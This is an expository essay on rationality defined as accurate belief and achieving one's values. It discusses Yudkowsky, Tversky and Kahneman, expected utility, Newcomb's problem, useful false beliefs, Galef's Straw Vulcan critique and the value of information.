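# Rationality as forming accurate beliefs and achieving one's values

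## What "rational" means here: accurate beliefs and achieved values

Philosophers, psychologists and economists use rationality as a standard for judging how people think and decide, but they disagree on what the standard is. In *Foundations of Rationality*, Chater (2025) calls it one of the most central concepts in cognitive science and one of the least well defined. Chater notes that some people use the word loosely for intelligence or reasonableness, while others use it only for following the norms that justify a piece of reasoning. Everyday usage is looser still. According to the blog post *confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012), economists often call an act irrational when it goes against the agent's own interest, psychoanalysts seem to mean "emotional", Hollywood treats reason as the opposite of love, and in conversation "that's irrational" often means "I disagree".

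Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped to found the discussion site Less Wrong, gave an influential two-part account of rationality, best known from *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009). Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values. Yudkowsky illustrates the first with a person who wrongly believes there is a bookcase in the room, walks over for a book and is disappointed. The second involves steering events towards outcomes one prefers. Yudkowsky sometimes calls this "winning", a slightly misleading word because nobody else has to lose. In the later book version, *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, "your values" covers anything a person cares about, including other people.

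The word "rational" is needed alongside "true" and "good" to describe ways of thinking. With it, one can say which methods tend to produce accurate beliefs or good results over many cases, and where people regularly fall short of them. A lucky guess is true, and a reckless bet that pays off is good for the gambler, but nobody learns from either how to guess or bet next time. Yudkowsky concedes that most uses of "rational" add nothing to "true" or "good". "It's rational to eat vegetables", for example, loses little if "useful" replaces "rational". "True" is also dispensable in "it is true that snow is white", but one still needs it to say that true models usually predict experiments better than false ones.

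Both notions are older than the essay. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society*, called action instrumentally rational when people use their expectations about things and other people as means to ends they have calculated. He distinguished this from "value-rational" action, which a person performs for its own sake, whatever its chances of success. Yudkowsky has no separate category for the second kind; in his terms, someone who cares about keeping a vow for its own sake has vow-keeping among their values.

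Jon Elster, comparing Weber with modern rational-choice theory in *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), explains why fitting means to ends isn't enough for rationality. Suppose a man wants to kill an enemy and believes that the best way is to stick a pin through a doll. Given that belief, it makes sense for him to pierce the doll. His wish may be immoral, but Elster locates the irrationality in his belief, which is transparently ill-founded. So the modern model also requires that people base their beliefs on the available information and put a sensible amount of effort into gathering it (a patient may die if the doctor orders too many tests). People's desires can properly affect how hard they look into a question, but shouldn't determine the answer, because wishful thinking is a poor way to get what they want. Instrumental rationality therefore depends on epistemic rationality.

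The closest earlier treatment of the epistemic half is Richard Foley's *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987). Foley held that the goal of belief is to believe now what is true and not to believe now what is false, and that a belief is rational if the believer would, on careful reflection, think that holding it served that goal. Alston (1989), in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, objected that a believer's own standards may be terrible. A woman with boundless faith in her intuition would approve, on reflection, of whatever she thinks she sees in a stranger's face. Alston also borrowed a case from Roderick Firth in which Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that a coachman is guilty. Holmes infers the coachman's guilt from the evidence, while Watson believes it because he thinks coachmen are criminal types. Foley agreed that something was wrong with Watson but denied that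 the origin of the belief made it irrational. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the fault is in Watson's method, and methods are judged by how accurate the resulting beliefs are, not by how the methods look to the person using them.

### A standard for belief

Accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the facts. Psychologists therefore often check whether a person's judgements obey the laws of probability, which apply whatever the facts are. The simplest is the conjunction rule: the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one.

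P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If fifty men in a group of a thousand play jazz, at most fifty are accountants who play jazz. In general, P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). Since P(A and not B) is never below zero, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A).

People break the rule easily. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a 34-year-old man called Bill as intelligent but unimaginative, good at mathematics and weak in the humanities. Participants then ranked eight statements about Bill by probability. Of 94 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 92% ranked "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" above "Bill plays jazz for a hobby". So did 86% of 56 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 83% of 32 doctoral students in decision science. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people rank by resemblance.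 Bill sounds like an accountant, so mentioning accountancy makes the jazz statement sound more like him, even though it could describe fewer men.

Participants may have taken "plays jazz" to mean "plays jazz and is not an accountant", in which case they weren't making a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested that explanation with their other character, Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a history of activism. They changed "Linda is a bank teller" to say that she was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement, but 57% of 75 participants still rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely. Training did help in a plain side-by-side comparison, where 36% of 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses gave that answer.

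Later work supports the effect but shows that it depends on the setting. Wong, Cheng and Feldman replicated it for Linda in a pre-registered study with 1,032 participants. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, the feminist bank teller received an average rating of 3.38 on a six-point probability scale, against 2.43 for the plain bank teller. Different people gave the two ratings, so no single respondent contradicted themselves; Tversky and Kahneman kept the word "fallacy" for direct comparisons by one person. In the experiments in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, participants made markedly fewer violations when they had a mild incentive, and far fewer when they could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. These results are a good reason to doubt how much the fallacy matters in real economic decisions, but not to doubt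 the conjunction rule itself, since participants followed it more often when they had an incentive or could consult others.

Beliefs can obey the rule and still be inaccurate, though. A person who gives 90% to "Bill plays jazz" and 80% to "Bill is a jazz-playing accountant" obeys it but may be very wrong about Bill. As Tversky and Kahneman put it, probability theory constrains how probabilities relate to one another but does not fix what they are. This leaves open how the theory relates to accuracy.

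A little arithmetic shows the connection. Score each probability by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower totals are better. Suppose someone gives 0.2 to "jazz" and 0.4 to "jazz and accountant", breaking the rule. Compare a person who gives 0.3 to each:

| The facts about Bill | Score for 0.2 and 0.4 | Score for 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
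| Plays jazz, is an accountant | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Plays jazz, is not an accountant | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Does not play jazz | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The second person's numbers are closer to the truth in every case. By this measure, the first person could have known, before learning anything about Bill, that a better pair of numbers was available. This fits Yudkowsky's stated reason for caring about probability theory, which is that he expects this style of reasoning to bring beliefs closer to reality.

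### A standard for action

For action the usual standard is expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a person is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 8 to them in any weather, since they stay dry but have to lug it about. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so carrying it is better. With a 10% chance, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so leaving it is better. At 20%, the two are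 equal. The choice changes with the forecast, even though the person's values stay the same.

A change in values can also change the choice, even when the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose the chance of rain is still 30% but this person minds a soaking less, so that getting wet is worth 5. The outcomes are ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores 7 + 1.5 = 8.5 and is the better choice. R. A. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, uses a similar pair of cases to show that utilities must reflect the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The zero point and the unit don't matter, so doubling every number and adding three changes no decision. Theorists justify using such numbers by deriving them from axioms about preference.

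Utility in this sense isn't money, and it can reflect unselfish preferences. As Briggs points out, someone may prefer giving to charity over spending on lavish dinners, or prefer dying to letting their child die, and the theory applies to them as it does to a miser.

P(o | a) can be read as an ordinary conditional probability or as the probability that act a would bring about outcome o, and the two readings can favor different choices. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 90% of the time offers a player two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. If dollars are treated as utilities and P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, taking the closed box alone has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has one of $101,000. Causal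 decision theorists reply that the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it holds. The two readings agree in the earlier umbrella example because rain doesn't depend on umbrellas.

Yudkowsky admits that such cases call the exact rules into question, and where the formalism fails he relies on the simpler idea of winning. He also concedes that nobody can do the full calculation for most real problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, nonetheless describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It lists the main challenges to the theory as infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

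### Attitudes that fit together and attitudes with good support

Philosophers often distinguish instead between structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, and substantive rationality, which is having attitudes that good reasons support. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip give the example of someone who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this means getting on the bike now, and doesn't intend to get on the bike. We can tell that something is wrong without knowing whether the shopping is worth doing. Their example of a substantive failure is staking one's life savings on a horse race. The gambler's attitudes may fit together, but there are strong reasons against the bet.

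The distinction lets philosophers criticize incoherence without endorsing every way of resolving it. In a case that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but it doesn't follow that Jo has a good reason to use a cleaver, since giving up the plan to kill Jay would also restore coherence.

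This division cuts across the one between belief and action:

| | Attitudes that clash | An attitude that lacks good support |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rating "accountant who plays jazz" as likelier than "plays jazz" | Believing in astrology |
| Action | Intending to shop but not to take the bike ride one thinks necessary | Staking one's life savings on a horse race |

Yudkowsky's definitions easily cover three of these cells. Believing in astrology fails on accuracy, and the two clashes get in the way of accuracy or of achieving one's aims. The horse race is harder to classify. If the gambler overrates the horse, the fault lies in a belief. But if the gambler judges the odds correctly and wants the thrill of the race more than anything the savings could buy, the bet may well have the highest expected utility, and so not be irrational on the two-part account. A philosopher who believes in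 substantive reasons for action can still call it irrational. The two-part account therefore has an outside standard for beliefs, the truth, but none for what people ultimately want.

Not everyone accepts the philosophers' division either. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that some writers, including T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. That view is much less popular among epistemologists, most of whom think that a person who ignores the evidence is irrational even if their beliefs are coherent.

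Three claims go with the two-part account, and all of them have critics. The first is that thinking can be rational without being slow. Yudkowsky says hunches and perceptions can be more or less rational, whereas some psychologists assign rationality mainly to System 2, their label for slow, effortful reasoning, over the fast and automatic System 1. Chater finds this unsatisfying because rational models of the mind tend to succeed best with vision and the control of movement, which are quick. The second claim is that being rational does not settle a person's terminal values, which are what the person wants for its own sake. Decision theorists usually work on this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes their subject as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate. The third claim is that a rational person's values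 must at least be consistent with one another. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option among the three to aim for, however good their methods are.

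## What counts as effective: good methods, luck and useful false beliefs

Under both of Yudkowsky's definitions, a way of thinking is judged by how well it works. That can be measured by how things turned out, by what the thinker's evidence gave reason to expect, or by how the same method performs over many cases. These measures mostly agree, because good evidence and good methods usually bring good results, but luck can make them differ.

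### Results, evidence and track records

Suppose ten million people each pay $2 for a lottery ticket and one of them wins $10 million. Judged by actual results, the winner did very well. But on the evidence available when they bought it, the ticket had an expected return of $1, half its price. The method does no better over many cases, since the buyers together spend $20 million and get $10 million back. A week of daydreaming may still be worth $2 to some buyers, whether or not they win.

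A sensible decision can also turn out badly. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, imagines a diner whose fish contains salmonella but shows no obvious sign of it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call the diner Lois in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Lois eats the fish and falls ill, it would be odd to call her irrational.

Broome uses the case to argue against the idea that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the fish whether or not Lois knows about it, so this idea implies that she is irrational. One repair is to count only the reasons that people believe they have. Lois would then be rational, but so would someone who eats obviously rotten fish because they see no reason not to. Another repair, which Kiesewetter and Worsnip report, is to count only the reasons that a person's evidence makes available. This seems better,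 because it excuses Lois, who had no evidence of the salmonella, but not someone who ignores obvious signs that the fish is rotten. Kiesewetter's *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness* defends the link between rationality and reasons against Broome.

The track-record measure is harder to apply to Lois because the result depends on how one describes her method. She is eating fish that looks and smells fresh, which rarely makes anyone ill, but she is also eating fish from this batch, which may make everyone ill. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The result also depends on her surroundings. If a third of the fish in Lois's town carried salmonella but looked and smelled fresh, her method would be unreliable there, though she would have the same evidence as a diner in a safe town.

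Philosophers disagree over a similar question about belief. Some hold that a justified believer must have access to supporting evidence, while reliabilists require only that a reliable process produced the belief (Bondy 2012, *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*). A belief based on good evidence can still be true by luck. In one of Bondy's examples, Bill sees Cindy fall from an airplane without a parachute and concludes that she will die that morning. She lands in deep water, swims ashore and is then killed by a falling coconut. Bill's belief was true and he had excellent grounds for it, but those grounds had nothing to do with how she died.

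Yudkowsky's word "systematically" suggests judging methods over many cases, but people can only choose between methods using the evidence they have. A workable reading is that a method is effective if the available evidence supports expecting it to do well over the cases a person is likely to meet. On this reading, the lottery winner made a bad choice and Lois made a good one. If the town's doctors then published the infection figures, she would be irrational to carry on as before.

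This also deals with an objection that a contributor to Less Wrong raised against the site's own introductions to the subject. Winning doesn't guarantee that a person is rational, and being rational doesn't guarantee that they will win, so a definition should pick out something systematic and internal to the person. Another contributor had pointed out that a gift of $10,000 helps people achieve their goals, and asked whether it makes them more rational. It doesn't, because the money plays no part in how they decide. (A calculator is a harder case, since it does affect the quality of their decisions.)

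The objection is sound, but results still matter. According to *Seq Rerun Rationality Is Systematized Winning*, a short summary on the same site, it is a warning sign if someone who breaks your rules of reasoning predictably and consistently beats you, though "Rationalists should win" was never a promise of invincibility. The comparison also has to be with how such people do on average. If the lottery were the only way to become rich, every rich person would have made a bad bet, and most people who made the same bet would be poorer.

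### Newcomb's problem

The slogan about winning grew out of a case in which people who break an apparently sound rule predictably get richer. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky presents Newcomb's problem with a superintelligence called Omega as the predictor. Omega has been right about all 100 previous players, and it leaves before the player chooses. Box A is open and holds $1,000, while box B is closed and is full only if Omega predicted that the player would take it alone.

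| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking B alone had much the higher expected value when the predictor was right 90% of the time, but the predictor doesn't have to be that good. If it is right with probability p, the choices are worth:

Take B alone: $1,000,000p

Take both: $1,000p + $1,001,000(1 − p) = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p

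Taking B alone therefore comes out ahead whenever p is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because the choice can no longer affect what is in B. In either column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky replies that players who reason causally leave with $1,000, while those who take only box B leave with $1 million. He thinks people should find out which ways of choosing do best and let that shape their idea of what is reasonable, rather than settle what is reasonable first and only then ask whether reasonable people do well.

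Causal theorists answer that the game rewards irrational people. Wolfgang Schwarz takes this position in *On Functional Decision Theory* for a version in which the player can see into both boxes. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, but grants that most people who take both leave with only $1,000.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce has a character called Rachel give the reply. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, and her friend Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would be richer if she were the type to refuse. But the predictor knew she wasn't, so $1,000 was the most she could get, and turning it down would have left her with nothing. She wishes she had been offered what Irene was offered, but that doesn't mean she thinks Irene chose well.

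Yudkowsky agrees that winning some prizes would not be evidence of rationality. A being might reward people for having a certain gene, or for always picking the last option in alphabetical order. But Omega pays everyone it expects to take B alone, however they arrive at that decision. The only thing Rachel envies about Irene is therefore her choice, and Yudkowsky's definition of rationality includes never envying another person's mere choices.

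That rule is different from a ban on regretting one's own choice, which would be impossible to satisfy in some cases. Pruss (2025) imagines a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two closed boxes they expect the player to leave behind. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, the chosen box holds the money 40% of the time and is worth $400 on average, while the other is worth $600. As soon as the player picks either box, they have reason to wish they had picked the other. The player can still satisfy Yudkowsky's rule, because people who picked the other box also average $400. Someone who tossed a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee would do better, with an average of $500.

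Even causal theorists accept that a player who can bind themselves to taking only B before Omega makes its prediction should do so, because this causes Omega to fill the box. Once the prediction is made, the causal theorist assesses a single act with the contents of the boxes fixed, while Yudkowsky assesses a way of choosing by how people who use it fare. Since the two-part account defines instrumental rationality in terms of methods, it favors taking only B. But that doesn't refute Rachel, who can accept that Irene's way of choosing is more profitable and still deny that leaving $1,000 behind is the rational act. Yudkowsky says that the essay is not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory.

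### Is it empty to favor whatever works?

Yudkowsky would give up any rule of reasoning that systematically loses, including Bayesian probability theory. In a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander likes that this lets people rely on intuition and rules of thumb. Someone who deletes an email from a Nigerian prince without estimating its expected value is being sensible. But Alexander also objects that nobody can be against "whatever works", so favoring it seems to commit a person to nothing. He was writing about a dispute between Steven Pinker, who had published a book in praise of rationality, and Howard Gardner, who had criticized it. Both presumably like succeeding at things, so if rationality means only that, it is hard to see what they were arguing about.

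Alexander's own answer is that rationality is the study of how to find truth. He compares a geologist with a prospector who has a knack for finding diamonds but can't explain it. A mining company should certainly hire the prospector. But a geologist who discovers that diamonds turn up where deep crust has risen to the surface can teach this to others, look for other signs of such crust and ask whether a laboratory could reproduce the same conditions. Like the prospector, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan once found the truth in a way that nobody else could learn from. He heard a problem, knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and it came to him.

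This leaves room to disagree about whether formal study can ever do better than well-practiced intuition. Alexander thinks it's possible but unlikely that it never will. He notes that for much of medical history, doctors with theories about the four humors did worse than village healers with herbs, even though having theories at all eventually led to modern medicine. Gardner could coherently say the same is true of reasoning today.

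However, the answer fails as a definition of rational thinking. It describes what a student of rationality does but leaves open whether the prospector's own thinking is rational. Under the two-part account, his thinking is rational, at least about diamonds, because his hunches are reliably accurate. The answer also covers only the search for truth and omits the other half of the account, achieving one's values.

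The charge of emptiness has a simpler answer. Everyone favors health, but the claim that a certain drug promotes it still has content, because it could be wrong. Likewise, everyone can accept the goal that a definition of rationality sets, and the same is true of claims about how to reach it. Two such claims are that people should trust experienced doctors' hunches and that they should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky treats his faith in Bayesian methods as another. He says that one cannot define rationality both as winning and as Bayesian theory, and that he favors the theory because he thinks it wins.

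Winning may still be a poor focus for students of rationality. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, another Less Wrong post, points out that people often succeed by copying their neighbors and working hard, and that calling every successful strategy "rational" makes the word less useful. Success in life also comes slowly and depends heavily on chance, so it reveals little about whether a particular thinking technique helped. The post makes a modest, believable case for studying reasoning mainly for problems where information is scarce and common wisdom falls short, such as founding a company or responding to the first weeks of a pandemic.

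### When a false belief helps

So far accuracy and success have mostly gone together, but they can conflict when a person benefits from having a belief whether or not it is true. In an example Bondy adapts from John Heil, Alexei has good evidence that his wife is unfaithful. He knows that if he believes it, he will treat her coldly and their shaky marriage will end, which he desperately wants to avoid. When she tells him that everything is fine, he believes her. Bondy also describes Winston, who lives under a dictatorship and would be safer if he believed that his society was free, because he would then never let slip that it wasn't.

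On the two-part account, each man's belief is epistemically irrational but may be instrumentally rational. Both can be true because the two standards measure different things. The men still have a way to decide what to believe, because "values" covers everything a person cares about, including knowing the truth. Alexei can use the instrumental standard to weigh his wish for an honest marriage against his wish for a lasting one. He may not be able to act on the result, though, because people can't usually believe something just by deciding to.

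The placebo effect, which looks like an even clearer case of a useful false belief, involves two beliefs. A patient who expects a pill to relieve pain may feel less pain even if the pill contains no drug. The belief that the pill contains a painkiller is false, but the belief that they will feel better after taking it may be true, partly because they believe it. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk et al., 2010) tested whether the false belief is necessary. Of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, some received pills openly described as placebos and the others received no pills. After three weeks, 59% of the patients on placebos reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others. This suggests that some of the benefit is available without deception, although the trial can't show how much of the difference was physical, because the patients rated their own symptoms and knew whether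 they were getting pills.

Julia Galef, then president of the Center for Applied Rationality, accepts in her Rationally Speaking post that people can gain from thinking too highly of themselves. Others know less about a person's abilities than the person does, so they treat confidence as a clue and may trust or like an overconfident person more. But she also cites evidence of harm. In several experiments, people with especially high self-esteem took on harder tasks, failed more often and ended up with less money. In another study, traders who credited their own skill for random successes did worse in their real trades, though this comparison alone can't show that the illusion was the cause.

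Galef has a good answer to the claim that nobody would start a company without overconfidence. If a company is worth founding given its actual odds, but fear holds the person back, overconfidence helps only by canceling out the fear. The person would do better still with accurate beliefs and the ability to act on them. If the odds make the company a bad idea, overconfidence just leads the person to start it anyway. She advises showing the world as much confidence as one plausibly can while keeping an accurate picture for one's own decisions. This won't suit everyone, since some people can't look confident without feeling it.

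People also need accurate beliefs to tell which false ones are useful. Alexei must first see what his marriage is like to judge whether his belief is worth having. Once he believes his wife, he may no longer notice when the illusion starts to do more harm than good. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* applies this worry to groups. The first members may have the judgment to make occasional exceptions to accuracy, but people who join because exceptions are allowed will be less able to tell whether they are winning.

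In politics, error can be almost free for the person who makes it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that many voters hold confident, biased beliefs about the economy because those beliefs feel good and cost them almost nothing. Suppose a bad policy would cost a voter $1,000, and the chance that their vote decides the election is one in ten million. The expected cost to them of voting for it by mistake is

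$1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.0001

which is a hundredth of a cent. If a comforting belief is worth even one cent to the voter, they gain by keeping it. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". It differs from simply not bothering to learn about politics, since someone who knew that they were uninformed could remain unsure. If millions of voters act this way, however, the policy passes and each of them loses the full $1,000.

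The calculation assumes that voters care only about themselves. Suppose the policy would cost each of 300 million citizens $1,000, or $300 billion in total. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the outcome, the expected cost of voting wrongly is $30,000. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at 1% of their own therefore has about $300 at stake, far more than most comforting beliefs are worth. Since values in Yudkowsky's sense include concern for others, Caplan's voter is instrumentally rational only if that concern is very weak. Many voters do care about their fellow citizens, and for them a careless political belief is both epistemically and instrumentally irrational.

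### Whether accuracy is only a means

These cases may suggest that accuracy matters only because it usually helps people get what they want. On this view, epistemic rationality is one kind of instrumental rationality. W. V. Quine called the study of how people ought to form beliefs a branch of engineering, the technology of truth-seeking. The view is attractive because a single standard would cover both belief and action, and nobody would have to explain why people should follow the evidence regardless of their goals.

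Defenders of the view usually say that a belief is epistemically rational if it serves a specific goal, such as having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If any goal counted, Alexei's belief that his wife is faithful would wrongly qualify as epistemically rational because it saves his marriage.

Thomas Kelly, in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), objected that people often lack any such goal, yet the evidence still bears on what they should believe. Most people don't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but strong evidence that he was would still give them good reason to believe it. Kelly also considers someone who plans to see a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. If a friend blurts out the ending, the viewer has excellent reason to believe it, although believing it serves none of their goals and spoils one.

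Defenders of the instrumental view can reply that people rarely know in advance which truths they will need, so following the evidence everywhere is a good policy. This is a strong argument for the habit, but it doesn't explain individual cases. The filmgoer may be certain that they will never need to know the ending, and the friend's words are still evidence of it. Defenders can also reply that people depend on what others tell them, so a community has an interest in its members following the evidence even when the members have no such interest themselves. That fits the filmgoer better. But a sole survivor on an island, with no community, would still have reason to believe it was raining when they saw rain.

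Bondy also rejects the instrumental view, while accepting that true beliefs are often good to have. The objection doesn't threaten Yudkowsky's definition of epistemic rationality, which depends on whether a method makes beliefs more accurate, not on whether the believer wants accuracy. Goals can still properly guide what people look into. The filmgoer can reasonably leave the room before the friend discusses the film. If the filmgoer stays and hears the ending, not wanting to know it is no reason to doubt what they heard.

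## Why rational thinking is not the same as slow thinking

On the two-part account, rationality depends on how well a way of thinking works, so a quick hunch can be rational and a long calculation irrational. Popular fiction often gives the opposite impression by making its rational characters cold, cautious and devoted to calculation. The best known is Mr. Spock, the half-human, half-Vulcan science officer in the television series *Star Trek*. Vulcans are aliens who try to live by logic and suppress their emotions.

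Julia Galef discussed such characters in a 2011 talk, which Less Wrong published with a transcript as *Communicating rationality to the public*. She calls them "Straw Vulcans", a term from the website TV Tropes. Writers make a Straw Vulcan fail so that passion or intuition can succeed, much as a debater attacks a straw man, a weak version of the other side's view. Galef defines epistemic and instrumental rationality as Yudkowsky does, and argues that Spock follows five rules that no rational person would.

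### Spock's five mistakes

Galef argues that it is irrational to expect other people to be rational when the evidence shows they often aren't. In one Star Trek episode, Spock's shuttle crashes on a planet with hostile inhabitants. He shows off the crew's superior weapons, expecting the aliens to see that they can't win and run away, but they get angry and attack. Spock calls their reaction illogical, and the ship's doctor, McCoy, blames Spock's "precious logic" for the disaster. Galef thinks the plan failed because Spock falsely believed the aliens would act rationally, even though he had repeatedly seen others act on their feelings. She found the same confusion in an article that called Google "too rational" because its engineers hadn't foreseen that customers would mind the company revealing their closest email contacts. The engineers had misjudged their customers, which doesn't mean they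 were too rational.

Another rule is to wait for all the information. When a huge black blob appears in front of the ship and the crew begin to fall ill, Captain James Kirk asks Spock what it is, and Spock replies that he has too little information for an analysis. This caution makes sense when there is time, but waiting can use up time and money or increase the danger. Galef compares information to a sandwich. It may be worth paying an extra dollar for a much better one, but not an extra $300 for a slightly better one.

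Galef makes the same point against the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a critic of the usual theory of rational choice. Gigerenzer describes a man who spends years researching the probable consequences of marrying each candidate, then finds that the woman he chose has married someone who simply fell in love with her. Galef replies that a man who wanted the best outcome would have considered that he would lose candidates while he did his research.

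Spock also distrusts intuition. When Kirk beats him at three-dimensional chess, Spock says Kirk's "illogical approach" sometimes has advantages. But if the aim is to win, an approach that reliably wins can't be illogical.

Intuition belongs to the fast and automatic System 1, which relies heavily on heuristics, rules of thumb that use only part of the available information or computation. A well-known puzzle shows how heuristics can mislead. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

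The slower, more effortful System 2 gets this puzzle right, but Galef doesn't think it is always the better choice. A chess master can glance at a board and see a checkmate three moves away. Someone who compares cars on paper may concentrate on price and mileage, which are easy to list, and overlook how much they like driving each one. Deliberate reasoning is more useful in unfamiliar situations, or when a person has reason to distrust the source of a hunch. For example, Galef says a hunch about whether AI will cause a disaster may come from films, since robot uprisings make better stories than machines that work as intended. Slow reasoning can also go badly wrong. In a study Galef mentions, teenagers did weigh the risks and benefits of taking drugs or speeding, but weighed them poorly. An article about the study raised the question of whether the teenage brain was "too rational".

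The fourth rule is to have no emotions. Spock, who believes he has killed Kirk, smiles when Kirk walks in and then quickly composes himself. Galef grants that emotions can distort judgment. Anxious people, for example, overestimate risks. But a person who didn't care about any outcome more than another would have no goals for their reasoning to achieve.

Feelings may also help people choose. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in reacting emotionally to one's own thoughts. They did as well as others on tests of reasoning but had trouble keeping jobs and relationships. When Damasio offered one of them a pen or a cheap wallet, the patient took about twenty minutes to pick the wallet, then left a message asking to swap it for the pen. This story counts against the idea that people would reason better without feelings, though a single case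 can't show how much feelings contribute to healthy people's decisions.

Finally, Spock admits to valuing only things that can be measured, such as efficiency. He explains his smile as relief that Starfleet had not lost "a highly proficient captain". Galef thinks he has this backwards, because proficiency matters for what it leads to, such as friends staying alive. She also cites an internet commenter's example of excessive rationality, in which a driver refuses to take a beautiful road because another is 0.2 miles shorter. If the driver would value the view more than the fuel saved, taking the shorter road is irrational.

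*On Straw Vulcan Rationality*, a tongue-in-cheek post on Less Wrong, argues that the Straw Vulcan idea is unfair to real Vulcans, who master their emotions, while Spock is an insecure half-Vulcan who controls his badly.

### When more thought stops paying

Galef's sandwich suggests a general argument:

1. Thinking takes time and effort.
2. The thinker could use that time and effort for other things they value.
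3. So a method that serves the thinker's values stops when more thought would cost more than it gains.

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares thinking to travel. A person could walk from Oxford to London, but doing so may be irrational when there is a train, because the walk uses up time and energy. If time and energy matter when people choose what to do with their bodies, it would be odd to ignore them when people choose what to do with their minds.

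The second step has exceptions. Someone stuck on a delayed train may have nothing better to do than think, and someone who loves puzzles may enjoy it. In these cases the argument supports thinking longer. The argument also applies to people who care only about accuracy, since checking one belief leaves less time to check others.

Decision theorists can calculate how much an answer is worth before anyone looks for it. Suppose a person must choose between two options. Option A is worth 60. Option B is worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, so its expected value is 50. Without further information, A is better. But an hour's research would settle what B is worth. If the answer is 100, the person will take B, and if it is 0, they will take A and still get 60. Researching first is therefore worth, on average,

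0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

compared with 60 for choosing A now. The difference is 20, so the research pays only if the hour costs the person less than 20.

The information is valuable because it could change the choice. If A were worth 95, the research would raise the average only from 95 to 97.5. If A were worth 100, the research would add nothing, since no finding could make B the better option. This is why it can make sense to agonize over two job offers but not over two brands of salt, even though the facts about salt are just as easy to look up.

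Real research rarely settles a question completely, and later hours usually add less than earlier ones. Suppose the first hour gives an answer that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. If the answer favors B, then B is now worth 80 on average, so the person takes it. If the answer is against B, they take A. Each answer is equally likely, so the average is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. The table continues the calculation for longer research that is more reliable, at a cost of 7 an hour:

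| Hours of research | Chance the answer is right | Average value of the choice | Value after the cost of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 80% | 70 | 63 |
| 2 | 90% | 75 | 61 |
| 3 | 95% | 77.5 | 56.5 |

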